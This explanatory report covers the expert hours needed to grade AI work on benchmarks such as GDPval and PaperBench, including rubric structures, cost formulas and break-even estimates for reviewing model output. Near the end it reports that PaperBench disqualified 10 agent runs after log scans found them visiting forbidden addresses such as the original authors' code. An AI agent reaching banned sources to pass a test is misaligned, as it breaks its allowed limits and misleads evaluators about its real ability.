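# Expert time spent grading AI-produced professional and research work

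## Why some AI work has to be graded by experts, and how the effort is counted

Expert grading means paying people who know a trade to judge the quality of an AI system's work in that trade. Developers and researchers use it to test AI systems on professional or research work, such as legal memos, financial models, animations or attempts to repeat a published experiment. It takes a lot of time, and a few projects that depend on it have published figures on how much.

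Experts usually grade AI work as part of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that testers run on different AI models to compare their results.

### What a machine can score

The easiest benchmarks to grade are scored by software. For a multiple-choice test, someone writes down the correct letter for every question in advance, and a few lines of code count the matches. Programming tasks can work similarly. The benchmark's makers write unit tests, short programs that run the submitted code on known inputs and check the outputs. Two models may write quite different code, but the tests can grade both without anyone reading it. Once the answer key or the tests exist, scoring another model takes almost no effort.

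Multiple-choice questions can be graded with an answer key, but the short list of options limits the possible answers and may hint at the right one, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Scores on these questions may also correlate poorly with scores on open-ended ones. The paper gives the example of ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark that OpenAI rewrote from multiple choice into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic.

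Open-ended work has no answer key. Two good lawyers given the same facts can write memos with hardly a sentence in common, while a bad memo can share many sentences with a good one, so matching text is a poor way to grade them. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) describe string-matching and older automatic language metrics as cheap, but prone to miss meaning and to fail when the formatting or phrasing changes.

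Some work, such as a slide deck, is judged partly on how it looks. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, professionals grading finished work often weighed structure, style and aesthetics along with correctness (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Grading a replicated study also takes judgment. In *PaperBench*, an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) write that the output "cannot be programmatically graded". A computer can run the submitted code, but a grader still has to decide whether that code implements the paper's method and whether the numbers support the paper's claim. Comparing it with the original authors' code would not settle the matter, because Starace and colleagues found that the original code was often incomplete or buggy.

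Tasks within the same profession can differ in whether they need expert grading. Even a long professional task can be quick to grade if its maker can reduce the result to a single value. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of law, banking and consulting tasks, includes investment-banking tasks whose whole answer is one number, such as an updated earnings figure. Getting that number may take hours of spreadsheet work, but it can be checked at a glance.

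### Three ways of reaching a verdict

A *deliverable* is the finished product that a task asks for, such as a report, spreadsheet, video or code repository. A *verdict* is one grader's judgement of one deliverable or a pair of deliverables. Experts reach verdicts in three main ways.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the grader decides which of two deliverables is better, or that they tie. For example, an accountant might compare two unlabelled budgets for the same client and pick one. Often one of the two is a *reference deliverable*, the human-made work that the AI's work is judged against. GDPval's graders make this kind of comparison.

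*Holistic grading* means making one overall judgement without a list of criteria. For example, an architect looks through a floor plan and decides whether a client would accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a freelance-project benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, used holistic grading. Its graders also saw a human-made version of the work, so a holistic judgement can involve a comparison.

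A *rubric* is a checklist for grading a piece of work. For example, a lawyer grading a memo marks whether it names the right statute and whether it gives the correct filing deadline. Rubrics vary in size. Those in *APEX-Agents* have between one and ten true-or-false criteria, about four on average. *UpBench* (2025), which draws its tasks from a freelance labour market, has experts write 5 to 20 criteria per job and label each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall (something the work should avoid). *PaperBench* arranges its rubrics as trees, splitting each broad requirement into narrower ones until it reaches *leaf criteria*, which are small enough to pass or fail outright. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the items under it. If a branch has two leaf criteria with weights 3 and 1, and the work meets only the first, the branch scores 75%.

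None of the three methods suits every task. Pairwise comparison needs a second deliverable and, as Dev and colleagues note, is of limited use when testers want a finer scale than better or worse. Rubrics work poorly for deliverables whose merits are hard to write down. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first and found that a design could satisfy the listed items and still fall below a professional standard. A holistic verdict avoids this problem, but it leaves less of a record of why a deliverable failed unless the grader also writes a justification.

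Graders differ whatever the method, so projects usually collect more than one verdict on the same work. *Agreement* is how often, or how closely, two graders' verdicts match. Training does not always produce it. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study of recorded calls, three raters used a shared scale with written anchors and had a calibration meeting. Their average scores for clarity of speech still ranged from 3.74 to 4.85 on a five-point scale, so a product's score from a single rater would have depended heavily on which rater it was.

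Many projects have since added an *AI grader*, a language model with its own prompts and tools that gives verdicts in place of a human expert. Human hours are still the standard of comparison, because developers usually check these graders against expert verdicts.

### The grading bill

*Production time* is the number of hours a human expert needs to make the deliverable for a task. *Grading time* is the number of hours a human expert needs to reach one verdict on it. The *grading ratio* is grading time divided by production time. If one engineer needs eight hours to draw a bracket and another needs two hours to judge a drawing of it, the ratio is 0.25.

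The average ratio of grading time to production time depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one task takes an hour to do and half an hour to grade, and another takes 19 hours to do and one hour to grade. The ratios are 0.5 and about 0.05, and their mean is roughly 0.28. Total grading time divided by total production time is 1.5 / 20, or 0.075. Both averages are correct, but the mean of the ratios weights the tasks equally, while the ratio of the totals weights them by production time. The average times published for a whole benchmark normally allow only the ratio of the totals to be calculated.

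The human grading bill for one model is a product of four numbers:

**hours = tasks × samples per task × graders per sample × hours per verdict**

A sample is one attempt by the model at a task. Testers often collect several because a model given the same request twice will produce different work. A hypothetical benchmark with 10 tasks, 2 samples per task, 3 graders per sample and 1.5 hours per verdict would take 10 × 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 90 hours to grade, more than two working weeks for one person. Because the factors multiply, going from one sample per task to two doubles the grading time, as does doubling the time per verdict.

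The hours per verdict and the number of verdicts in the formula must use the same unit, either one grading of a whole deliverable or one score on a single criterion. These units are easy to confuse in any rubric. The three Salesforce raters, for example, scored 209 recordings on eight qualities each, which Sayyad and colleagues count as 5,016 ratings. But there were only 627 pairings of a rater with a recording, because each pairing produced eight ratings. Multiplying the minutes spent on a recording by the number of ratings would overstate the work eightfold.

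In pairwise comparison, the number of verdicts depends on how the deliverables are paired. If graders compare each AI deliverable with one reference deliverable, the number of verdicts grows in proportion to the number of deliverables. If they compare every deliverable with every other, it grows roughly with the square, so 30 deliverables require 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 verdicts. Testers who want to rank many models therefore tend to compare a sample of the possible pairs.

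Converting hours into money adds more uncertainty. Starace and colleagues used a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour for an expert in machine learning. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on how to check AI graders with fewer human labels, cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist. The 90 hours in the invented example would cost $9,000 at the first rate and $45,000 at the second. Some graders are also not specialists of this kind, and the Remote Labor Index used a mix of trained workers and subject experts.

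### Costs paid once and costs paid for every model

The formula leaves out the work done before the first model is tested. Someone has to recruit the experts, write the tasks, collect or commission the reference deliverables and, where there is a rubric, write and check it. Starace and colleagues report that each paper's rubric and its accompanying clarifications took many tens of hours of labour over several weeks. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of slide-editing tasks, people spent about 150 hours developing rubrics, even though language models wrote the first drafts. Six experts revised the drafts and then swapped them for a second round of review.

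One cheaper option is to buy existing work. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 per project for the brief, the input files and a reference deliverable. That price is what freelancers accepted for sharing an old job, and it has little to do with what the job cost to produce.

Some grading also does not need to be repeated when a new model appears. The experts behind *APEX-Agents* graded their own reference answers against each rubric to make sure the answers and rubrics matched, and GDPval's tasks each went through an average of five human reviews.

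Experts have to grade again whenever a new model is tested, or an old model is run with a new prompt or a longer time limit, because each run produces deliverables that nobody has read. The total over several models is the one-off hours plus the number of models times the grading hours per model. If the invented benchmark took 200 hours to build and each model takes 90 hours to grade, total grading time passes building time with the third model and reaches 900 hours by the tenth. A benchmark with an answer key takes the same 200 hours or more to build, but almost no time to grade after that. This difference matters more than the hours spent on any single round of grading, because AI developers release models often and test many versions that they never release.

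### Where published hours come from

Projects don't have to publish their grading time. McCaslin and colleagues ask them to report the number and qualifications of human graders, whether the grading was blind and how far the graders agreed, but not the hours spent. Their document does mention an average of eight minutes per question, but only in an invented example of good reporting. The real figures available come from four kinds of source, some more trustworthy than others.

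Software logs are the most direct way to measure grading time. Patwardhan and colleagues used task-monitoring software to measure GDPval's grading time, which averaged 109 minutes. Logs cannot easily distinguish reading from a break taken with the window open, and someone still has to choose which entries to average. The GDPval average covers only the first time each expert graded a given task. An expert who returns to a task has already studied the request and the reference files, so later gradings are probably quicker, and an estimate of total time that applies the first-time average to every grading is probably too high.

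Production times are mostly self-reported. In GDPval, the professionals who wrote the tasks reported the times and other professionals checked them, but Patwardhan and colleagues warn that they may still be too high or too low. The Remote Labor Index relies on freelancers' own reports of how long finished jobs took them. Most of the jobs with known dates were done within the previous five years. People forget false starts, and they may round up to the hours they billed. The *APEX-Agents* times are weaker evidence still, because experts recorded how long they *expected* a professional to need. Errors in production time also distort the grading ratio. If the true production time is half the reported one, the true ratio is double the reported one.

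Even when people record their hours as they work, the total depends on which hours are counted. When Starace and colleagues had people with doctoral training in machine learning attempt the PaperBench tasks, they included hours when a participant's computer ran experiments unattended, such as overnight. That is reasonable for comparing the elapsed effort of people and AI agents, but it doesn't measure hours of expert attention.

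A third kind of figure comes from graders working under a time limit. Mazeika and colleagues asked graders to spend at most 20 minutes comparing an AI deliverable with the human one, and to stop early if they found a flaw that made the work unusable. The average was 11.4 minutes. This time was measured, but the instructions affected it. Since nearly all the AI work failed, the average mostly reflects how long people take to reject a bad deliverable. Judging a good one should take longer, and Mazeika and colleagues expect the times to rise as the AI work improves. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that graders given too little time may turn in superficial or inconsistent grades.

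The last kind of figure is a number of hours assumed in order to estimate a cost. PaperBench's comparison of human and AI grading assumes that a human takes 12 hours per paper, although the same paper reports that expert grading took "tens of hours" in preliminary trials. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), a study of how research facilities choose among requests to use their instruments, assumes one hour per human review and says that most of the uncertainty in its estimate comes from this number. The assumption does little harm within the study, which puts human review at 346 to 823 times the cost of a language model. If a review took only 15 minutes, the range would still be about 86 to 206 times. The assumption becomes a problem when a later writer quotes the one hour as a finding about how long reviewers take.

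## GDPval: professionals comparing finished work side by side

GDPval takes its name from gross domestic product. OpenAI picked the nine sectors that contribute most to US output and, within them, 44 mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and order clerks. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI publicly released five per occupation, or 220, which it calls the gold subset. All the published grading times and costs come from this subset.

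### What the grader does

Each task consists of a request and the deliverable a professional made for it. About two-thirds of the tasks also include reference files. On a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues show a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new members can stay on the property while they build a house. The task is to make a PDF that shows staff how to book these stays. It comes with two Word files, one with the steps and one with screenshots to illustrate them.

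The grader must work in the same occupation, so another concierge grades this task. After reading the request and the Word files, the grader opens at least two unlabelled deliverables, for example a human concierge's PDF and one from GPT-5. The grader ranks them by how well they meet the request and writes down the reasons. In OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders rate an AI deliverable as better than the human one, as good as it, or worse. A model's score is either the share of comparisons it wins or the share it wins or ties.

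This could plausibly take more than an hour, because the concierge has to check the booking steps in both PDFs against the Word file, see whether the screenshots match the steps, and decide which document a new colleague would find easier to follow. Some tasks look harder to grade. In one, a manufacturing engineer has to design a fixture that lets one person, instead of two, test a cable-spooling truck, and the grader has to work out whether each design would function.

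OpenAI also mentions scoring rubrics, which the task writers created to make grading more consistent. The paper discusses rubrics when it describes the AI grader, but describes the human verdict only as a ranking with reasons. The human grading is therefore closer to judging two or more whole deliverables together than to working through a checklist.

Grading takes longer when graders write out their reasons, but developers can learn things from the reasons that they can't learn from a ranking alone. Patwardhan and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons into types of failure. For GPT-5, about 5% of all samples had broken formatting and about 2% had factual errors. The researchers also prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check the layout before submitting them. This removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and the model's win rate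 rose by five percentage points.

Removing model names from the filenames didn't fully hide who made each file, because the researchers left the style and content unchanged. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders who suspect that a memo came from an AI may judge it more harshly or more leniently. That could bias the win rates, but it probably affects the hours spent grading less.

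### Who did the grading

Patwardhan and colleagues report recruiting professionals through LinkedIn and similar sites and by approaching people directly, and did none of the grading themselves. They screened applicants' CVs, gave them an AI-assisted interview and had prospective graders complete an extra questionnaire about their occupation. They accepted about one applicant in ten. Everyone needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation, and the experts averaged 14 years. Most were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

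The experts' pay started at $40 an hour and depended on their occupation, their region and the strength of their CV. People on an hourly rate have little reason to hurry, but project staff monitored average handling time and occasionally offered bonuses for completing more work, subject to quality checks. The experts chose how many tasks to do in one session. The published data are not enough to tell whether these conditions made the logged times longer or shorter than a professional would need at work.

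### 109 minutes to grade, 404 minutes to produce

The appendix of the GDPval paper has the most detailed figures, which are averages over the 220 tasks:

| | Production | Grading | Grading as a share of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 27% |
| Cost | $361 | $86 | 24% |

The 27% is the ratio of 109 minutes, the logged average for first-time gradings, to 404 minutes, which comes from the task writers' own reports from memory.

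The dollar figures are estimates, not what OpenAI paid. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the hours by the US median wage for each occupation, which they note probably understates the market price of such experienced people. Grading takes 27% of the production time but a smaller percentage of the production cost, even though both costs use the same wages, because the average production hour works out at about $54 and the average grading hour at about $47. This would happen if longer tasks tend to come from better-paid occupations while grading times vary less. A 40-hour legal task would then add many expensive hours to the production total but only a few to the grading total.

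The paper's main text gives the average time per comparison only as "over an hour". That is consistent with 109 minutes, but it would be an odd way to describe nearly two hours. Perhaps the average in the main text covers every comparison, including the quicker ones by experts who already knew the task.

The production times differ more. A summary table for the same 220 tasks gives a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes), while the cost analysis gives 404 minutes. If 569 is right, grading takes 19% of production time instead of 27%. The paper does not explain the difference. The table may average estimates from several experts per task, while the cost analysis uses the reports of the people who submitted the tasks, but this is a guess. A few very long tasks could also change the mean a lot, since half the tasks take five hours or less and the longest takes 100. The main text gives an average of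 seven hours, which fits the 404 minutes, but it is safer to put GDPval's grading ratio at 19% to 27% than to quote 27% alone.

### The bill for one model

For the main results, the researchers collected three samples from each model on every task, and three different professionals graded each sample. The number of verdicts per model is therefore:

**220 tasks × 3 samples × 3 graders = 1,980 verdicts**

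At one hour per verdict, grading one model takes 1,980 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person, and costs about $94,000. At 109 minutes per verdict and the same average wage, it takes about 3,600 hours and costs about $170,000, or $86 per verdict. The paper compares seven models this way, so the full comparison needed 13,860 verdicts, or between about 14,000 and 25,000 hours. There were also side experiments with different prompts and levels of reasoning effort.

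Grading one model takes about 2.4 times as long as producing all the human deliverables did. The 220 deliverables took about 1,480 hours to make, at 404 minutes each. One verdict takes about 27% as long as making one deliverable, but each task gets nine verdicts per model.

The estimate of 3,600 hours is probably too high, partly because it assumes that graders are new to the task each time they give a verdict. If the same three professionals grade all three of a model's samples on a task, and the second and third gradings each take half as long as the first, the total falls to about 2,400 hours. The average falls to about 73 minutes per verdict, which fits the paper's "over an hour" rather well. The halving is an assumption, though, and the paper does not report how samples were divided among graders.

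Experts could also rank several deliverables together. A grader who ranks one human deliverable and three AI ones makes three comparisons with the human work but only has to read it once. If the software recorded 109 minutes for such a session, each comparison would have taken about 36 minutes. Savings that large can't have been typical if the average comparison took over an hour. But ranking deliverables together at all brings the total down from 3,600 hours, so the true figure is probably closer to 2,000 or 2,500.

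### When checking AI work saves time

Patwardhan and colleagues used the grading time to examine whether professionals would save time by giving a task to a model, reviewing the result, and doing the whole task by hand only if the result wasn't good enough.

Let *H* be the production time, *R* the time to review the model's deliverable, *M* the time the model takes to make it, and *w* the model's win rate against the human deliverable. The professional always spends *M* + *R*. With probability 1 − *w* the model's work falls short, and the professional spends another *H* redoing it. The expected time is:

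**T = M + R + (1 − w) × H**

Using the model saves time if T is less than H. Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives the break-even point:

**w > (M + R) / H**

The paper reports that GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than a human, so *M* is about 4.5 minutes. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, above the break-even rate of (4.5 + 109) / 404, or about 28%. Its expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and 404 / 360 gives the published speedup of 1.12. GPT-4o took about 1.2 minutes per task but won only 12.5% of the time. Its expected time is about 464 minutes, and 404 / 464 gives the published 0.87, so trying GPT-4o first makes the job slower.

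The same calculation reproduces the published speedups for the other two models in the analysis. The model times and break-even points here are worked out from the paper's figures:

| Model | Win rate | Model time | Break-even win rate | Speedup, one attempt | Speedup, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 min | 27.3% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 min | 27.5% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
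| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 min | 27.6% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 min | 28.1% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The model takes only a few minutes, compared with 109 for grading, so its speed hardly matters and the break-even win rate is almost the same as the grading ratio. OpenAI announced that models could do GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, but added that these figures left out human oversight. Once a professional has to review the work and sometimes redo it, GPT-5's 90-fold speed advantage shrinks to a saving of about 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours.

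Review time also limits how much a better model can help. If a model took as long as GPT-5 and won every comparison, the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking each deliverable, so the speedup could not exceed a factor of about 3.6.

The last column of the table covers a professional who keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. After *n* failed attempts the professional gives up and does the task by hand. The expected time is:

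**Tₙ = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H**

As *n* grows, this approaches (*M* + *R*) / *w*, the time per attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts needed. For GPT-5 that is about 291 minutes. For GPT-4o it is about 880 minutes, more than twice as long as doing the task by hand. The break-even point is the same however many attempts the professional allows, which is clearer if the formula is written as a difference from *H*:

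**Tₙ − H = (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) × ((M + R) / w − H)**

The first bracket is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether (*M* + *R*) / *w* is greater or less than *H*. Trying again increases the saving from a model above the threshold and the loss from a model below it.

### How far to trust the break-even point

The calculation leaves out several things that would make AI assistance look better. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that human work often needs review too, by its author or a supervisor. If that review also takes 109 minutes, doing the job without AI takes 513 minutes instead of 404. With the same review added to any work the professional redoes, the break-even win rate falls to about 22%. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the human deliverable is unsatisfactory.

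GPT-5's speedup of 1.12 on a single attempt also assumes, harshly, that a professional throws away every deliverable that doesn't beat the human one. GDPval had other experts rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost their comparisons. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the new expert preferred the AI's version. The remaining ratings, roughly half, were acceptable but weaker than the human work. If a professional redid only the bad and catastrophic deliverables, the speedup would be about 2.2.

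GDPval describes its formula for repeated attempts as too hard on the models, because professionals would improve their instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. But the formula is also too generous in giving every attempt the same chance of success. A model that has failed a task once may be unable to do it, and further attempts then waste review time.

Using averages also makes the savings look too large. The published speedups put the average win rate and average production time into the formula, but Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Models therefore fail more often on the tasks that take longest to redo. If a model wins 80% of the time on a one-hour task and 20% of the time on a nine-hour task, the average win rate is 50% and the average length is five hours, which gives an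 estimate of 2.5 hours of redoing per task. The correct figure is (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 9) / 2, or 3.7 hours.

Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly 2% of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The formula counts such a failure as a few hours of redoing the work, the same as for a badly formatted spreadsheet, and assumes that the reviewer notices it. GDPval acknowledges that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can far exceed the value of the time saved.

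The formula also leaves out the work of writing the request. GDPval's requests include all the context the model needs, but in an office someone would have to gather that context and write it down. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse.

Finally, checking a model's work in an office may take more or less than 109 minutes. GDPval's graders read at least two deliverables and wrote out their reasons, while a professional checking a model's draft would read one and might already know the background. But a lawyer who has to sign a memo may check it more carefully than a grader who only has to decide which of two memos is better. The 28% is therefore a rough guide to how good a model has to be before checking its work is worth the time. It would be about 20% with the summary table's longer production time.

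### Results since 2025

In September 2025 the best model on GDPval was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83.0% wins or ties for GPT-5.4, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. In April 2026 it reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, which means the professionals' work was judged better in about 15% of comparisons. It also reported 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

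Professionals probably still grade the work, though the evidence is better for some models than for others. The 2026 poster by Patwardhan and colleagues describes blinded comparisons by experts and reports wins or ties for the top model in roughly 74% of them. This matches the 74.1% that The Decoder, a technology news site, gives for GPT-5.2 Pro, so experts very likely graded that generation of models. For later models, Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes GDPval's scoring as a blinded comparison by a domain expert. However, Epoch AI takes its results from the public leaderboard and does not independently confirm who graded each model. OpenAI's score tables for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 list percentages but not who the graders were or how many hours they spent.

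Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, adapted OpenAI's tasks into a separate benchmark called GDPval-AA. It found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. On the usual scale, a 45-point gap means that the higher-rated model should win about 56% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* also uses blind pairwise comparisons on the 220 public tasks, but an Elo gap between two models doesn't show how often either would beat a human professional.

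The review-and-redo formula would give a speedup of about 2.3 for a model with GPT-5's speed and GPT-5.5's score, if the professional accepted ties as well as wins. This estimate uses the 109-minute review time from 2025, when even the best model lost more than half its comparisons, and better work probably takes longer to judge.

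## PaperBench: checking a research replication against hundreds of criteria

PaperBench's graders have much more to read than GDPval's. Starace and colleagues released the benchmark in April 2025 to test whether AI agents can rebuild the experiments of a machine-learning paper from scratch. The agent submits a code repository, and the grader checks it against a rubric with hundreds of criteria. In preliminary trials, an expert took "tens of hours" to grade one attempt, compared with one to two hours for a GDPval verdict.

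### What the agent hands in

The benchmark has 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning chose as Spotlight or Oral papers, its categories for highlighted work. The papers cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning and probabilistic methods. Starace and colleagues left out papers whose experiments need several linked machines, commercial models with secret weights, or new data from human participants.

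The agent receives the paper and a short addendum with clarifications from its authors. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code or other people's replications, and it doesn't see the rubric. It has to write all the code for the experiments, plus a script called reproduce.sh that runs everything.

When the agent finishes, the testers copy its repository to a fresh machine and run the script there. This produces a log, which is a text record of the run, and usually result files such as tables and plots. Rerunning the code lets the grader distinguish numbers the experiments produced from numbers the agent typed into a file.

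The agents' instructions explain the grading with a toy example, an imaginary paper in which a short program counts the letter "r" in "strawberry" and gets three. The grader checks that the repository contains a program for counting the letter, that reproduce.sh ran it, and that the output file gives the answer 3. For a real paper, the grader makes the same kinds of checks for every experiment in the main text.

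### Three types of leaf criterion

The rubrics have a type of leaf criterion for each of these checks. One of the 20 papers, *What Will My Model Forget?*, is about predicting which examples a language model will start getting wrong after an update. Its rubric includes these criteria, in simplified form:

- **Code Development:** the repository contains code that runs a particular language model on a test set and marks its answers.
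- **Execution:** the script ran the prediction method with one component removed, on every combination of model and dataset in the paper, and recorded the scores.
- **Result Match:** the recorded scores show that removing this component makes the predictions worse in every combination.

The grader needs different files for each type:

| | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
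| Documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| Run script | yes | yes | yes |
| Log of the run | no | yes | yes |
| Output files | no | no | yes |

Starace and colleagues drew up this list for their AI grader, but a human grader needs the same evidence. The Code Development criteria are probably the slowest for a person to check. For example, one criterion requires the code to rescale a reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down. The grader has to find the few lines that do this in an unfamiliar repository and make sure nothing elsewhere undoes them. Searching for a particular phrase won't always find those lines, because programmers can write the same step in different ways.

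The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaf criteria in total. About 44% are Code Development, 49% are Execution and only 7% are Result Match. In principle the Result Match criteria would be enough, because replicating a paper means getting its results. The researchers added the other two types so that agents could earn partial credit. No agent tested at release scored above 1.4% on Result Match, so without the other types nearly every agent would have scored close to zero.

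Most of the grader's work therefore goes into assigning partial credit. An expert checking only whether the results matched would have about 28 criteria per paper instead of about 416.

### From leaf criteria to a score

The grader scores each leaf criterion 1 or 0. Each criterion above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top of the tree is the score for the whole attempt.

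Suppose a paper claims that a new training method is more accurate than an old one. An invented rubric for it might have two branches, one for the method with weight 1 and one for the experiment with weight 4:

| Branch | Leaf criterion | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The code implements the new training method | Code Development | 3 | 1 |
| Method | The code slows the training down on the paper's schedule | Code Development | 1 | 0 |
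| Experiment | The code tests both methods on the same data | Code Development | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment | The script ran both tests and recorded the accuracy | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment | The new method has the higher accuracy | Result Match | 2 | 0 |

The method branch scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 0.75. The experiment branch scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4, or 0.5. The total is:

**(1 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.55**

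The attempt scores 55%, although it meets three of the five criteria, or 60%. A criterion's share of the total score is the product of its shares of the weight at each level. The failed Result Match criterion has half the weight in its branch, and the branch has four-fifths of the total, so the criterion is worth 40 points out of 100. The schedule criterion is worth a quarter of a fifth, or 5 points.

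The 5-point criterion could easily take longer to check, because the schedule might be spread over several settings files, while the accuracy figures are probably in one output file. Starace and colleagues set the weights by importance, not difficulty, and neither is a good guide to grading time. An expert who skipped the low-weight criteria could save hours and change the score only slightly, but PaperBench grades every leaf.

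### How long an expert needs

The researchers wrote the rubrics by splitting each requirement until they estimated that an expert could check it in less than 15 minutes. The rubrics have 8,316 of these leaf criteria across 20 papers, or about 416 per paper, so by that estimate an expert would need less than 104 hours to check an average paper.

That would be most of three working weeks for one attempt, which is a lot even for "tens of hours". But 15 minutes was the upper limit for a criterion, so the typical time must be shorter. The limit was also an estimate made while writing the rubrics, and it assumes that the expert already knows the paper, so reading it takes extra time.

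The average hides large differences between papers. The shortest rubric has 69 leaf criteria and the longest has 1,963. Half the papers have fewer than 200, while the five longest rubrics contain about 65% of all the criteria. The table shows how long grading would take at the 15-minute limit, and how much time each criterion would get if grading the whole attempt took 12 hours, which is the figure the researchers used to estimate costs:

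| Rubric | Leaf criteria | Total at 15 minutes each | Time per criterion in a 12-hour grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 69 | 17 hours | 10 minutes |
| Median | 192 | 48 hours | 4 minutes |
| Average | 416 | 104 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| Longest | 1,963 | 491 hours | 22 seconds |

Twenty-two seconds is too short to study code properly, but the longest rubric may not require graders to do so. That rubric, for a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations, has 1,815 Execution criteria. Many of them probably repeat one check for different settings of the same experiment, in which case a grader could settle dozens at once by reading the log for a few minutes.

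Poor attempts can also be much quicker to grade than nearly complete replications. If the agent didn't write a reproduce.sh script, every Execution and Result Match criterion fails automatically. In the longest rubric, this settles 1,837 of the 1,963 criteria before the grader reads any code.

"Tens of hours" is hard to turn into a single number because Starace and colleagues don't report how many experts took part in the preliminary trials, which papers they graded or how good the attempts were. The figure could mean 20 hours for a typical paper or 80 for a long one. It is good evidence that grading takes days rather than hours, but not of much else.

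### The $1,200 estimate

The researchers assumed that an expert needs 12 hours to grade each paper, which comes to $1,200 at $100 an hour, compared with about $66 for their AI grader.

Twelve hours is at the low end of "tens of hours", or arguably below it. At the same hourly rate, 20 hours would cost $2,000 and 40 hours $4,000. The paper doesn't explain why it uses 12. The estimate appears in a chart about the partial replications that the researchers graded by hand to test AI graders, and these may have been quicker to grade than the attempts in the preliminary trials. The $1,200 figure is best treated as a cautious guess at the cost of one grading.

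### Grading a model by hand

Starace and colleagues ran each model three times on every paper in their main experiment. If one expert graded each attempt in 12 hours, the bill for one model would be:

**20 papers × 3 attempts × 1 grader × 12 hours = 720 hours**

That would cost $72,000 at $100 an hour. GDPval's human grading takes longer per model, probably 2,000 to 2,500 hours, because it collects 1,980 verdicts while PaperBench would need only 60, though each GDPval verdict takes far less time. With three graders per attempt, as in GDPval, PaperBench would take 2,160 hours, about the same as GDPval.

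Testing each model only once would save two-thirds of the hours, but the scores would be much less reliable. With one set of instructions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at the same paper. The researchers therefore recommend several attempts per paper.

Grading fewer criteria would also save time. A lighter version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips running the submitted code and keeps only the Code Development criteria, which reduces the average from 416 criteria per paper to about 184. A human grader's time would fall by a smaller proportion, because reading code is probably the slowest part of the job. The scores of OpenAI's o1 model on the two versions were also only weakly correlated.

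The whole study involved 646 runs, counting variations in instructions and running time. At 12 hours each, grading them by hand would take:

**646 × 12 = 7,752 hours**

Those 7,752 hours are nearly four years of full-time work for one person and would cost about $775,000. At 20 hours per attempt, grading would take almost 13,000 hours. These totals are illustrative because an AI grader scored the runs. Experts could need fewer than 7,752 hours, since most of the attempts were poor. The best model in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and the agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, so there was often little output to inspect. An expert who graded many attempts at the same paper would also get faster.

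People also had to check for cheating. A program searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, such as those of the original authors' code, and a person reviewed any matches. The team disqualified 10 runs. The grading hours don't include this work, which probably added little time.

### Writing the rubrics

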